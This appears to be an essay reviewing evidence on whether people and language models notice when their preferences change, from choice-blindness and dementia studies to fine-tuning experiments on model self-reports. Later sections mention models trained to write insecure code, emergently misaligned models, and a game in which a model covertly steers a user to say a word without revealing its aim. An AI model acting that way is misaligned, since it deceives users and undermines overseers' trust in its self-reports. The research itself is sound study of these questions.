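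Wolfe and Williams tested whether the same thing happens with beliefs. In an online survey at the beginning of the semester, they asked undergraduates to rate from 1 to 9 how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and invited only those with fairly firm views to take part. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of them read a text of about 1,900 words that argued for one side. They rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and then tried to recall their original rating. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 117 students after six to ten weeks. The averages below put believers and disbelievers on one scale, from 1 (firmest) to 5 (unsure).

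| Text the student read | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, agreeing with the student | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 1, disagreeing | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 2, agreeing | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |
| Experiment 2, disagreeing | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

In both experiments, students who read a text they disagreed with changed their belief by nearly 1.8 points on average, and they remembered their original belief as about three quarters of the way towards the new one. They were therefore aware of roughly a quarter of the change. Because this is an average, a few students may have remembered perfectly while many noticed nothing.

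Any group selected for firm views should drift somewhat towards the middle of the scale, but students who read a text supporting their view were selected in the same way and moved by less than half a point. Attention to the text also seems to have made no difference, since Wolfe and Williams found no relation between how well students remembered the text and how well they recalled their earlier belief. One weakness is that everyone stated their current belief immediately before trying to recall the old one, which may have made the two answers more similar.

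All four accounts can explain these results. On the transparency account, the students evaluated the question afresh, so they would report the new attitude whether or not they noticed the change. An inner sense that detects only present states would produce the same reports. Bem favoured an inferential explanation, on which people work out their attitudes from their behaviour, including the essays they have just written. On that explanation, the essay may have changed only what the writer believed her attitude to be.

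The experiments can't settle this, because the experimenters measure the new attitude by asking people what it is. Suppose a student's preference changed during the discussion but her belief about it did not. She would state her old view, and the experimenters would record that she hadn't changed her mind. To find such outdated beliefs, researchers need a second measure that doesn't rely on what people say.

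### When behaviour changes and reports do not

Nisbett and Wilson looked for experiments that had such a measure. In one, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to go through it again. They told some people that the research was very important and others that the experimenter was merely curious. The second group had little reason to agree, so the researchers expected them to justify agreeing by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. This group did learn faster the second time, and their skin showed a weaker stress response. But they didn't describe the shocks as significantly less painful than the first group did.

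In one experiment, Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes and played sounds that these people believed were their own heartbeats. The sounds sped up before electric shocks but not when pictures of snakes appeared. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than a group who knew the sounds were meaningless, but the two groups' answers did not differ when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes.

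In most of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, the treatment also affected behaviour or physiology but had no significant effect on what people reported. They asked the investigators whether the participants whose behaviour changed most were those whose reports changed most. Only three could still supply the figures, and all three correlations were close to zero.

This is closer to the altered agent's mistake but doesn't demonstrate it. The comparisons are between groups, so they don't show that any one person repeated an old answer after she had changed. A small experiment can also miss a real difference in reports, especially if people use a rating scale differently. And someone who approaches a snake may be just as frightened as before but more confident that she can bear it, in which case her report of fear is correct. Lawlor and Carruthers would expect reports to lag behind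 behaviour and then catch up once people had observed what they did. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same people again later.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and explain those judgements by guessing at plausible causes. However, *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 62 papers published since 2016, found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions, though their understanding can be incomplete or wrong. Both conclusions are about how people reach a judgement, and someone can know what she prefers without understanding that process.

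### Choice blindness

Psychologists have also given people false beliefs about their choices while leaving their preferences alone. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the faces and gave participants the one they had turned down. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers named this *choice blindness*.

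Politeness probably doesn't explain why participants failed to mention the swap. The British Psychological Society reports that Johansson interviewed them afterwards and concluded that they had not been afraid to say something odd was going on. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* adds that the effect persists when researchers account for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure, and that experimenters have since looked for it well beyond faces.

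In these experiments, the swap gives the participant a false belief about which face she chose, but her preference hasn't changed at that moment. She has strong evidence for this belief, since the experimenter has just handed her the photograph. Unlike the altered agent's belief, hers was never true. Her mistake therefore doesn't show that people don't know what they prefer, or don't notice when it changes. If she only slightly preferred one face, she also had little to compare the photograph with.

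The reasons she gives can't come from remembering why she chose that face, because she didn't choose it. Carruthers would say that she is interpreting herself as an observer would, from the evidence in front of her. A transparency theorist could say instead that she is looking at the face and describing what is attractive about it, which she can do honestly with almost any face.

In later experiments, the same research group secretly altered people's answers to political questions. Many participants accepted the altered answers as their own, and when the researchers asked the questions again a week later, participants' attitudes had on average moved in the direction of the alteration. This supports the part of the constitutive objection that is about action, since it shows that a false belief about an attitude can help change the attitude to match. It also suggests that an outdated belief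 might become true again. If Marta keeps accepting invitations to parties and explaining why she enjoys them, she may come to prefer them again.

### Self-descriptions that fit an earlier personality

Studies of dementia provide the clearest reports of people describing themselves as they used to be. Frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front of the brain, often changes a person's character before it noticeably affects memory or reasoning. In *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005) studied 12 people with this illness, 10 with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older adults. Each filled in a questionnaire about their current personality. A close relative filled it in twice, once for the person now and once for the person before the illness. For the healthy adults, the earlier description covered the time before they retired or,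 if they were still working, five years before.

The questionnaire covers eight traits and gives standardised scores, on which ten points is one standard deviation in the general population. The table shows the average results for the patients with frontotemporal dementia. A minus sign in the last two columns means patients rated themselves lower than their relatives rated them.

| Trait | Change since the illness began, according to relatives | Patients' self-rating compared with relatives' rating of them now | Patients' self-rating compared with relatives' rating of them before |
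|---|---|---|---|
| Aloof, introverted | +21.9 | −20.7 | +1.3 |
| Gregarious, extraverted | −21.4 | +18.8 | −2.6 |
| Unassured, submissive | +16.6 | −15.4 | +1.2 |
| Assured, dominant | −16.0 | +8.9 | −7.1 |
| Cold-hearted | +10.8 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Warm, agreeable | −7.4 | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| Unassuming, ingenuous | −1.8 | −5.2 | −7.0 |
| Arrogant, calculating | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

On the first three traits, the patients' descriptions were far from how their relatives now saw them but within three points of how the relatives remembered them. Rankin and colleagues count six traits on which the patients' answers fit their earlier personality better, and two ties. That count is slightly generous, because they treat gaps that differ by less than two points as a tie, and the gaps for "assured, dominant" are 8.9 and 7.1. On that trait, the patients placed themselves about midway between their old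 and new selves.

The close match on several traits makes it unlikely that the patients filled in the questionnaire at random. Rankin and colleagues infer that the patients had not revised their self-image since they were last able to form an accurate one. *Authenticity and brain health* also suggests that such patients may have difficulty updating information about themselves.

Another possible explanation is that the patients were flattering themselves. According to their relatives, most of the large changes were for the worse, so patients who merely described themselves too kindly would also seem to be describing their former selves. The table contains some evidence of flattery, because the patients rated themselves as warmer and less cold-hearted than their relatives said they had ever been. But they also rated themselves as slightly less gregarious than they had been, which flattery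 doesn't explain. Patients whose character had improved would provide a better test, because if their self-image was outdated, they would describe themselves as worse than they now were.

The relatives' ratings may also be wrong. Someone exhausted by caring for a husband may exaggerate how cold he has become, or remember the years before his illness as happier than they were. The averages are rough because there were only 12 patients, who differed widely. Character traits also differ from preferences. Being aloof may involve preferring to be alone, but it also involves habits and manners, which a person could misjudge while knowing whether she wants to spend the evening alone.

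The Alzheimer's patients' self-image seemed to be up to date on some traits but not on others. They had become less dominant, and their self-ratings on that trait were closer to their relatives' current ratings than to the earlier ones. They had also become more submissive and less outgoing, but their self-ratings on those traits were within a point of their earlier personality. Someone can apparently keep track of one change in herself and miss another, which we wouldn't expect if people tracked all such changes with a single inner sense. The healthy adults' self-ratings didn't fit their earlier personality better on any trait, but they had changed so little that this hardly tests whether they would have noticed a change.

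Transparency accounts are difficult to test with a questionnaire like this one. A person can find out whether she wants to see her grandchildren by thinking about how nice it would be to see them, but she can't find out whether she is cold-hearted that way. That question prompts her to recall a description of herself. To learn whether these patients could still make fresh evaluations, researchers would have to ask them what they wanted to do that afternoon and then let them choose.

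*Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* describes a case that suggests where people's descriptions of themselves come from. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, was unaware that her behaviour had changed. Her description of herself didn't match her current behaviour, as reported by her daughter and a caregiver at her assisted living facility, but it did match her past behaviour, as reported by her daughter and son-in-law. She could still describe her daughter's character but not that of her caregiver, whom she had met more recently. K.R. seems to have lost the ability to learn what people are like, herself included, while keeping what she had learned before.

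*Self-awareness in Dementia* reports a similar division in mild and moderate Alzheimer's disease, where people typically keep factual knowledge about themselves even as they lose the sense of reliving their past. Healthy people may draw on the same kind of stored knowledge when they describe themselves. As long as their character stays the same, their answers will be correct, and nobody will be able to tell that they answered without examining their current character.

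## When a language model is retrained to prefer something else, do its self-reports follow?

Researchers had to rely on what K.R.'s relatives remembered to show that her description of herself was out of date. With a language model, they can record its choices before and after changing them by fine-tuning, and ask it at any point what it prefers.

Researchers can also stop the model from observing its own choices by asking about its preferences in a new conversation. A model sees only the text in its current context, so it can't look back at its earlier choices as the report-writing agent did when it counted short reports. An accurate answer then has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and fine-tuning changes those same weights. The event model of a private modification rests on the assumption that a developer can change a preference without changing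 the agent's belief about it. Whether fine-tuning does this is an empirical question.

### Preferences instilled through choices alone

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Each character shopped for one kind of thing, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. A character's two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, put the attributes on a common scale, and had the character pick the option with the higher weighted sum.

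Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 40 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these two features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first has a ceiling height of 0.75 and a floor area of 0.5, so it scores −60 + 20 = −40. The second has a ceiling height of 0.25 and a floor area of 1, so it scores −20 + 40 = 20. Macbeth therefore chooses the second condo, which has lower ceilings.

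The models trained on 50 such choices per character, none of which mentioned a weight. The test then had three steps:

1. The researchers gave each model 50 new choices per character, each in a separate context. From these they estimated the weights it was now using, by logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best account for a set of choices.
2. In other contexts, they showed it further pairs of options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100. It had to give the weights without giving its choice. They averaged ten such reports for each character.
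3. They correlated the reported weights with the estimated ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The fine-tuning changed the models' choices as intended, since the estimated weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' self-reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

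The weights had to be random because a model that knows nothing about its own choices can still guess that a buyer wants high ceilings, as most people do. If Macbeth had ordinary tastes, that guess would look like self-knowledge. With random weights, he is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so guessing from common sense doesn't help. But the fine-tuning didn't instil the weights perfectly, and if the models' choices still partly reflected ordinary tastes, such a guess would be partly right. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked the original models, which had never seen the training choices, to report their weights too. Those reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

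This check also bears on outdated beliefs, although the researchers didn't design it for that, because the original models' answers are the old self-reports. If GPT-4o had kept giving those answers after fine-tuning, its reports would have correlated with its new weights at 0.10. They correlated at 0.54, so its reports did follow its preferences, at least partly. How much of the old answers remained is harder to determine. GPT-4o-mini's old reports were unrelated to its new weights, and a set of numbers that correlates at 0.50 with one of two unrelated sets can still correlate with the other at up to about 0.86. The inaccurate part of its reports could therefore be mostly old answers or mostly noise.

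In a second round of fine-tuning, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, so that the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what, say, Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. There the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. (One difficulty with such training is that, according to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), it can also shift the behaviour that the model is learning to describe, so researchers should measure that behaviour again afterwards.)

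The lower figures in those pairs, 0.46 and 0.40, measure how well the models described preferences that fine-tuning had left alone. They described their newly instilled preferences at least as well, at 0.54 and 0.50. If changing a preference had left the models with an outdated belief about it, we would expect them to describe the new preferences less well. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people asked about the weights behind their own choices is about 0.80.

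Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning might have disposed the models to report the right weights as well as to choose by them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also point out that such reports may draw on stored self-knowledge, without the model monitoring its choice as it happens.

### Choices that change before the reports do

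A single test after training can't show whether choices and reports changed together. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, and tested at many points during training. They left the original weights as they were and trained *adapters*, small sets of additional weights attached to each layer of the model. For each of 100 characters they compared three sets of five numbers:

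- **Target preferences** are the random weights that determined the training choices.
- **Behavioural preferences** are the weights they estimated from the model's own choices.
- **Reported preferences** are the weights the model gave when asked, averaged over 24 reports.

A model's *decision performance* is the correlation between its target and behavioural preferences, and its *faithfulness* is the correlation between its behavioural and reported preferences. A model that learned the wrong weights but described them correctly would have low decision performance and high faithfulness.

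The largest model, Qwen3-32B, has 32 billion parameters, as the weights of a model are also called. It gave these results at two points in training:

| | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision performance | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Each step used 32 choices. By step 1,000, the model had seen about 320 choices per character and had learned most of what there was to learn about choosing, but its reports hardly described its choices. By step 3,000, when it had seen about 960 per character, its reports described its choices well, although none of its training examples contained a report.

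Before fine-tuning, all the models except the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) described their choices more faithfully than chance, and larger models were more faithful. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these models use common sense both to choose and to describe their choices. Fine-tuning then replaced the common-sense choices with random ones, and faithfulness fell sharply. In a comparison of five sizes, every model reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the 32-billion-parameter model began to regain its lost faithfulness.

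The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with clearly negative faithfulness, meaning they tended to report liking the attributes they chose against. Something in the training must have pushed the reports in the wrong direction, because outdated self-reports would be unrelated to the random new weights and should score near zero, or slightly above it if some old preferences survive. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the cause has to do with where these models store the preferences, but they regard the result as unexplained.

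All these figures come from models that had to answer at once. Qwen3 can also write out its reasoning first, and when Atkinson and colleagues switched this on for testing (but not for training), faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout, with no early collapse. That was a single run, and they don't say what the model wrote. It might have imagined a few purchases, noted which it would make, and worked out the weights from those. If so, the model early in training resembles Marta, who gets her preference wrong when she recalls her usual answer but right when she imagines the two evenings. The model would already have had the information for an accurate report but needed intermediate steps to use it.

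The delay doesn't always occur either. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 training configurations on two sizes of Gemma-4, a family of models from Google. Only runs with the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters, reached both a decision performance of at least 0.9 and a faithfulness of at least 0.8. In those runs the two scores rose together. In all the other runs that learned to choose well, faithfulness was 0.3 or lower. After retraining, a model's reports can thus fail to match its new preferences temporarily, for the whole of training, or not at all, and its choices alone don't show which has happened.

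### Where the model stores the preference

A language model processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the faithful and unfaithful versions of Qwen3-32B stored their new preferences in different layers. They removed the adapters from its 64 layers one after another and noted when the choices and reports stopped matching the target. The removals affected the version from step 3,000 five or six layers earlier than the version from step 1,000. The preferences seemed to have moved to earlier layers as training went on.

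Their explanation is that the model already had a mechanism for reporting its preferences before fine-tuning. If that mechanism uses the output of the middle layers, a preference stored in a later layer can still affect the choice but enters the computation too late to affect the report.

Atkinson and colleagues tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and didn't report faithfully when they trained all of them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more faithful, and it still learned to choose well. Training fewer weights might have been enough to cause this, so they also trained only the later layers, and faithfulness was near zero or negative. It therefore matters which layers store the preference, although they can't yet explain why longer training moved the preferences to earlier layers in the 32-billion-parameter model.

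A report is grounded as well as faithful if it depends on the same stored preference as the model's choices. To look for this, the researchers took the versions from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained a small extra adapter on top of each, using one new character's choices. They repeated this for many characters and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later version reported faithfully. They then estimated how much each part of the extra adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. The cosine similarity between these two sets of contributions is the model's *attribution similarity*. It is 1 if choices and reports depend on the parts of the adapter in the same proportions and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

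The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, the contribution to reports also peaked at layer 38, but the contribution to choices peaked at layer 49.

Attribution scores only estimate the effect of removing a part, so the researchers also switched parts on and off. They activated only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

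This is good evidence that faithful and unfaithful models differ internally, but it wouldn't tell a user whether to trust a particular model. The two groups' scores overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say that a low score is not strong evidence that a report is unfaithful. A model's reports could also be accurate without any shared cause, which would make them faithful but not grounded. Within the version from step 1,000, the characters it described more accurately had higher attribution similarity, but the correlation was only 0.2. Most of the internal evidence comes from one family of models and from small adapters, and all the preferences were weighted sums of five attributes. Full retraining of a model with less tidy preferences might work differently.

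### Is this an outdated belief?

At step 1,000, Qwen3-32B looks much like the report-writing agent on the morning after its preference was reversed. Its choices have changed, nothing in its context mentions the change, and it gives definite answers about its preferences that don't match its choices. By step 3,000 the comparison no longer holds, because its self-reports have changed too.

Even at step 1,000 the comparison is imperfect, because the preferences belong to fictional characters. A model that misreports what Gregor Samsa wants in a washing machine may be wrong about Samsa and not about itself, just as an actor can play a miser convincingly and still describe him badly. The misreport is arguably still an error about the model itself, since the researchers ask how heavily the model weighted each attribute, and those weights govern its choices whenever it chooses for Samsa. But they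 have no influence when nobody mentions him, whereas the report-writing agent's preference affects every report it is free to write.

The researchers also didn't establish that the model believes its answers. They told it to give five numbers and nothing else, so even a model with no settled view had to give numbers. An average of 24 reports could come from a mistaken model or an unsure one. The spread of those reports would be more informative, since a model with a firm but outdated belief should give nearly the same numbers each time.

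Most importantly, an inaccurate report need not be the old one. To find an outdated belief, researchers would have to compare the reports after training with the reports the same model gave before it. Random weights are useful here, because the new preferences are then unrelated to the old ones and the possible outcomes are easy to tell apart:

| What the model reports after training | Match with its old reports | Match with its new choices |
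|---|---|---|
| Its old preferences | High | Near zero |
| Its new preferences | Near zero | High |
| A mixture of the two | Moderate | Moderate |
| Guesses | Near zero | Near zero |

Faithfulness measures only the last column. A score of 0.25 could mean that the model reports a mixture or has just begun to report its new preferences. It could also mean that the reports haven't changed. With a decision performance of 0.82, the model's choices may still partly follow the old common sense, and the old reports would match that part.

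Neither Plunkett and colleagues nor Atkinson and colleagues give the figures for the middle column. Atkinson and colleagues measured what the original 32-billion-parameter model chose for each of the 100 characters, but used this only to show how far its choices had moved by step 1,000. The retrained model's reports should be compared with its old reports rather than its old choices. GPT-4o's reports of preferences that nobody had changed correlated with its choices at only 0.46, so a model could repeat its old answers exactly and still describe its old preferences poorly.

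In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a test, though they studied short outputs, not preferences. They first trained GPT-4o to predict its own answers. Shown "What is the next country: France, Japan, Portugal?", for example, it had to name the second letter of the country it would give. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other questions. They didn't train it to predict its new behaviour. On questions where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old answer 21.7 per cent.

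The predictions matched the model's new behaviour more often than its old behaviour, but at least 43 per cent matched neither. Some of the 21.7 per cent that matched the old behaviour must be coincidence, since a wrong guess at a letter will sometimes match the old one. Without knowing how often that happens, we can't say how many predictions were outdated. This model had already been trained to predict its own behaviour, unlike most models that developers retrain.

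### Describing a trained tendency

The weights in these experiments are hard to put into words. A model might find it easier to report a change that a single word can describe. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), the source of Plunkett and colleagues' method, Jan Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing gambles over safe payments, without ever describing the behaviour. The models trained to choose gambles could then say that they were risk-seeking.

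Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley's experiments on open models. One model learned to take risks and another to write insecure code. Others learned to play a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a particular word without saying it first or revealing the aim. The researchers then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety, whether it wrote secure code, and which word it wanted the user to say. The models' descriptions of themselves matched their training in all the answers about risk, 82 per cent of the answers about code, and about 70 per cent of the answers about the game.

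The question about risk allows only two answers. If the original model would have called itself cautious, a retrained model with an outdated belief about itself would answer "safety", but it never did. Another question included the fact that someone had fine-tuned the model to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and the model had to say which way. This is like telling the report-writing agent that a developer altered one of its preferences without saying which one. The retrained model could work out what had changed, although the report-writing agent couldn't.

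However, a coarse change might show up in self-reports more easily than a detailed one. Bozoukov and colleagues found that they could produce nearly all of the effect by adding the same set of numbers to the model's internal activity for every question. A general push towards risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk", just as a person in a reckless mood might do both without any self-reflection. No single push of that kind would give the right answer for 500 random weights, half of them negative. Betley's result shows that self-descriptions can follow a trained tendency, but the reports on Macbeth's condos are harder to explain without self-knowledge.

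Self-descriptions can also change back. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) concerns models that became harmful in many areas after fine-tuning that wasn't overtly harmful. The models rated themselves as more harmful at that stage than they did before the fine-tuning or after further training had undone it. This is encouraging, but a model that gives more alarming answers in general might call itself harmful for that reason alone.

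A similar difficulty affects an experiment by Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts so that the first or second word of its response would be one of 50 randomly generated labels, then asked it questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" Its predictions improved, even though it hadn't seen such questions in training. They limited its answers to the 50 labels to get a clearer signal.

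When the question is about the first word of its response, though, a model can answer correctly just by repeating the trained behaviour. If it had learned to respond to a prompt with a certain label, and gave that label again because the question contained the prompt, it would seem to have predicted itself. Naphade and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the model learns to treat its answers to prompts as answers to questions about those prompts. Asking about the second word is a somewhat better test, because the model has to give as its first word something it learned to say second.

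### When the new preference gets in the way of the report

The report-writing agent might give a shorter answer about its preferences because it had come to prefer short answers. A retrained model's new preferences can affect its self-reports in a similar way. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from recipes that used substitutes for these ingredients. Another received a higher reward for using fewer of the five. Neither was given an instruction to avoid anything.

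Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would choose for each of 100 new dishes. After training, the share of answers that left out all five ingredients rose from 4 per cent to about 90 per cent in both versions. Agarwal also asked the model to list any ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. Before training, it named 0.48 of the five on average. Afterwards, the first version named 0.16 and the second 0.07.

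The failed reports don't show that the models didn't know what they were avoiding, because a model can't say that it avoids garlic without writing "garlic", and the reward penalised that word in any context. The models also became much less likely to mention these ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use. The original model mentioned at least one for 93 per cent of dishes, the first version for 36 per cent and the second for 14 per cent. The training seems to have suppressed the words themselves, which would make the report fail whatever the model had learned about its own behaviour. Adding 20 examples in which the model correctly listed what it avoided didn't help.

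The original model's score is also odd, because that model avoided almost nothing, so it had little to report. The question may partly measure how readily a model mentions common ingredients.

Agarwal found that the model did much better when asked which ingredients it would use in a given dish. Its answers matched its recipes for 87.8 per cent of ingredients, while a method that always guessed each ingredient's usual status scored 77.4 per cent. This fits the idea that an agent can predict a particular choice more easily than it can describe itself in general. But in the same comparison the model avoided garlic in only 19 per cent of dishes, which can't be true of a model that leaves out all five ingredients in 90 per cent of its recipes. The 87.8 per cent may therefore come from a model that hadn't acquired the new behaviour, in which case we can't conclude from it that self-reports follow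 retraining.

### Different answers to the same question

So far we have assumed that a retrained model has one answer to give, either the old or the new. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested this assumption by asking models 175 questions, each 20 times in separate conversations. The questions were short and clear, and either had an obvious answer or concerned something important, so ambiguity or indifference was unlikely to explain a change of answer. Another language model then grouped the 20 responses to each question so that no one could sincerely give answers from two different groups.

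The standard models from Anthropic and OpenAI rarely contradicted themselves. The researchers used entropy to measure the spread of responses and converted it into an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all 20 responses agree and 2 if they divide equally between two positions. This number averaged 1.06 for the standard models and was about 2.4 for a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code.

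Betley and colleagues asked a model trained in this way to rate the security of its code from 0 to 100, and took the ratings as evidence that it could report its own misalignment. Graham and colleagues instead asked their version an open question about whether it differed from a standard AI assistant. In one response it said that it could generate malware and had trained on more "unsavory behavior", which is close to the truth. In another it claimed to specialize in romance writing. It often said that it followed rules and provided helpful information, as the original model might have. Accurate and absurd answers were both uncommon, and in most responses the model hinted that something was wrong without identifying it.

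The model gives confident answers that conflict with one another, so a user who asks once might hear its old self-description, a new one, or one that was never true. This differs from both holding an outdated belief and saying it can't tell. Graham and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes admits to bad intentions and at other times presents them as noble because the original model's habits remain active alongside the new ones, though they didn't examine its internal workings.

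An average can hide contradictions of this kind. If half of a model's reports gave Macbeth's weight for ceiling height as −80 and half gave it as +40, the average would be −20, which has the right sign but matches none of the reports. Plunkett et al. and Atkinson et al. both averaged the models' reports, which gives a more stable estimate but doesn't show how many of the individual reports a user could have relied on.

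Not every retrained model behaves this way, and how much a model contradicts itself depends on the training data. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned some models on economics answers with a political slant. When they mixed ordinary material into that data, the models contradicted themselves no more than the original did. They ran only a few trials of this remedy and didn't try it on the model trained on insecure code. Two of the most contradictory models also became noticeably worse at school mathematics, so the fine-tuning may have damaged them more generally, although others contradicted themselves without getting worse at it.

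## Does an accurate report show that the model looked inward?

Suppose the report-writing agent is a language model that prefers thorough reports and says so when a user asks. Its answer is correct, but at least four things could have produced it:

- **General knowledge.** The model has learned from its training text that AI assistants tend to write at length, and it describes itself as it would describe any of them.
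- **Inference from the context.** The conversation contains clues, such as two long reports that the model has just written.
- **A learned self-description.** The training that gave the model its preference also taught it to say "I prefer thorough reports", and it now says this whatever it prefers.
- **Access.** The internal state that makes the model choose thorough reports also produces its answer.

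A developer could separate these by reversing the preference, leaving everything else in the model unchanged, and asking again in a new conversation.

| Source of the correct answer | Answer after only the preference changes | Another way to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | "Thorough" | The model says the same about other assistants |
| Inference from the context | Whatever the new conversation suggests | Without clues, the answers become unreliable |
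| Learned self-description | "Thorough" | Changing only the description changes the answer |
| Access to the preference | "Short" | Someone who sees only the same text can't match its accuracy |

A model with a learned self-description would have an outdated belief, like the privately modified agent. A model that relies on general knowledge would give the same wrong answer, but it would have given that answer even if it had always preferred short reports. A developer couldn't privately modify a model with access to its own preferences, because the model's answer would change along with its preference.

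Fine-tuning doesn't make such a clean change. The experiments with Macbeth's condos ruled out general knowledge and inference from the context as explanations for the accurate reports, but the models may have learned a description of their choices along with the choices.

### Reports that bypass the preference

Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It occurs when an experimenter's action changes a state inside a model and also changes the model's report to match, but the change in the state doesn't cause the change in the report. For example, fine-tuning a model to take risks might also teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". If the model then stopped taking risks, it would still describe itself as risk-seeking.

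Morris and Plunkett know of only one general remedy: an intervention that could plausibly make the report accurate only through the state itself. Preferences are hard to change that precisely, but researchers can change a single number inside a network this way. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to report such numbers, such as how strongly one artificial neuron had responded to a particular word.

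On new text, the reports were highly accurate. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. If the reports had depended on the neuron, they would have followed the new value. The reports did no better than chance for neurons in late layers when the word came well before the question. The models had apparently learned to infer the value from other information that normally accompanies it. The reports followed the new value well only for neurons in early layers and words close to the question, with correlations of up to 0.86.

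Tang and colleagues then also overwrote values during training, and trained the models to report the new ones. This removed most of the bypassing. It also made reports of the neurons' natural values more accurate, especially on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. A neuron's value is much simpler than a preference, and the skill didn't carry over to neurons or layers the models hadn't practised on. But the experiment shows that bypassing does happen, and that a test of accuracy alone can miss it.

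### What models know about AI assistants in general

*Strangers to Themselves* tests whether general knowledge explains what models say about themselves. It covers nine evaluations of behaviour and twelve model entries, made up of six small to mid-sized models and three frontier models run both with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user disagreed. The model then had to predict these rates. If it knew its own behaviour, it would predict higher rates for the subjects in which it gave in more often.

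The researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between each set of predictions and the model's measured behaviour.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The average of other models' predictions about *themselves* matched the model's behaviour better than its own predictions did, at 0.35. When *Strangers to Themselves* compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers matched that model's own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25).

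Poor self-knowledge is hard to detect when all models behave alike, because each model then has little distinctive behaviour to know about. On the evaluation of general capability, only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. On two evaluations of whether models follow a company's policies while using tools, most of the variation was model-specific, but self-reports from a description were hardly better, at 0.01 and 0.08. Frontier models did not do detectably better than smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

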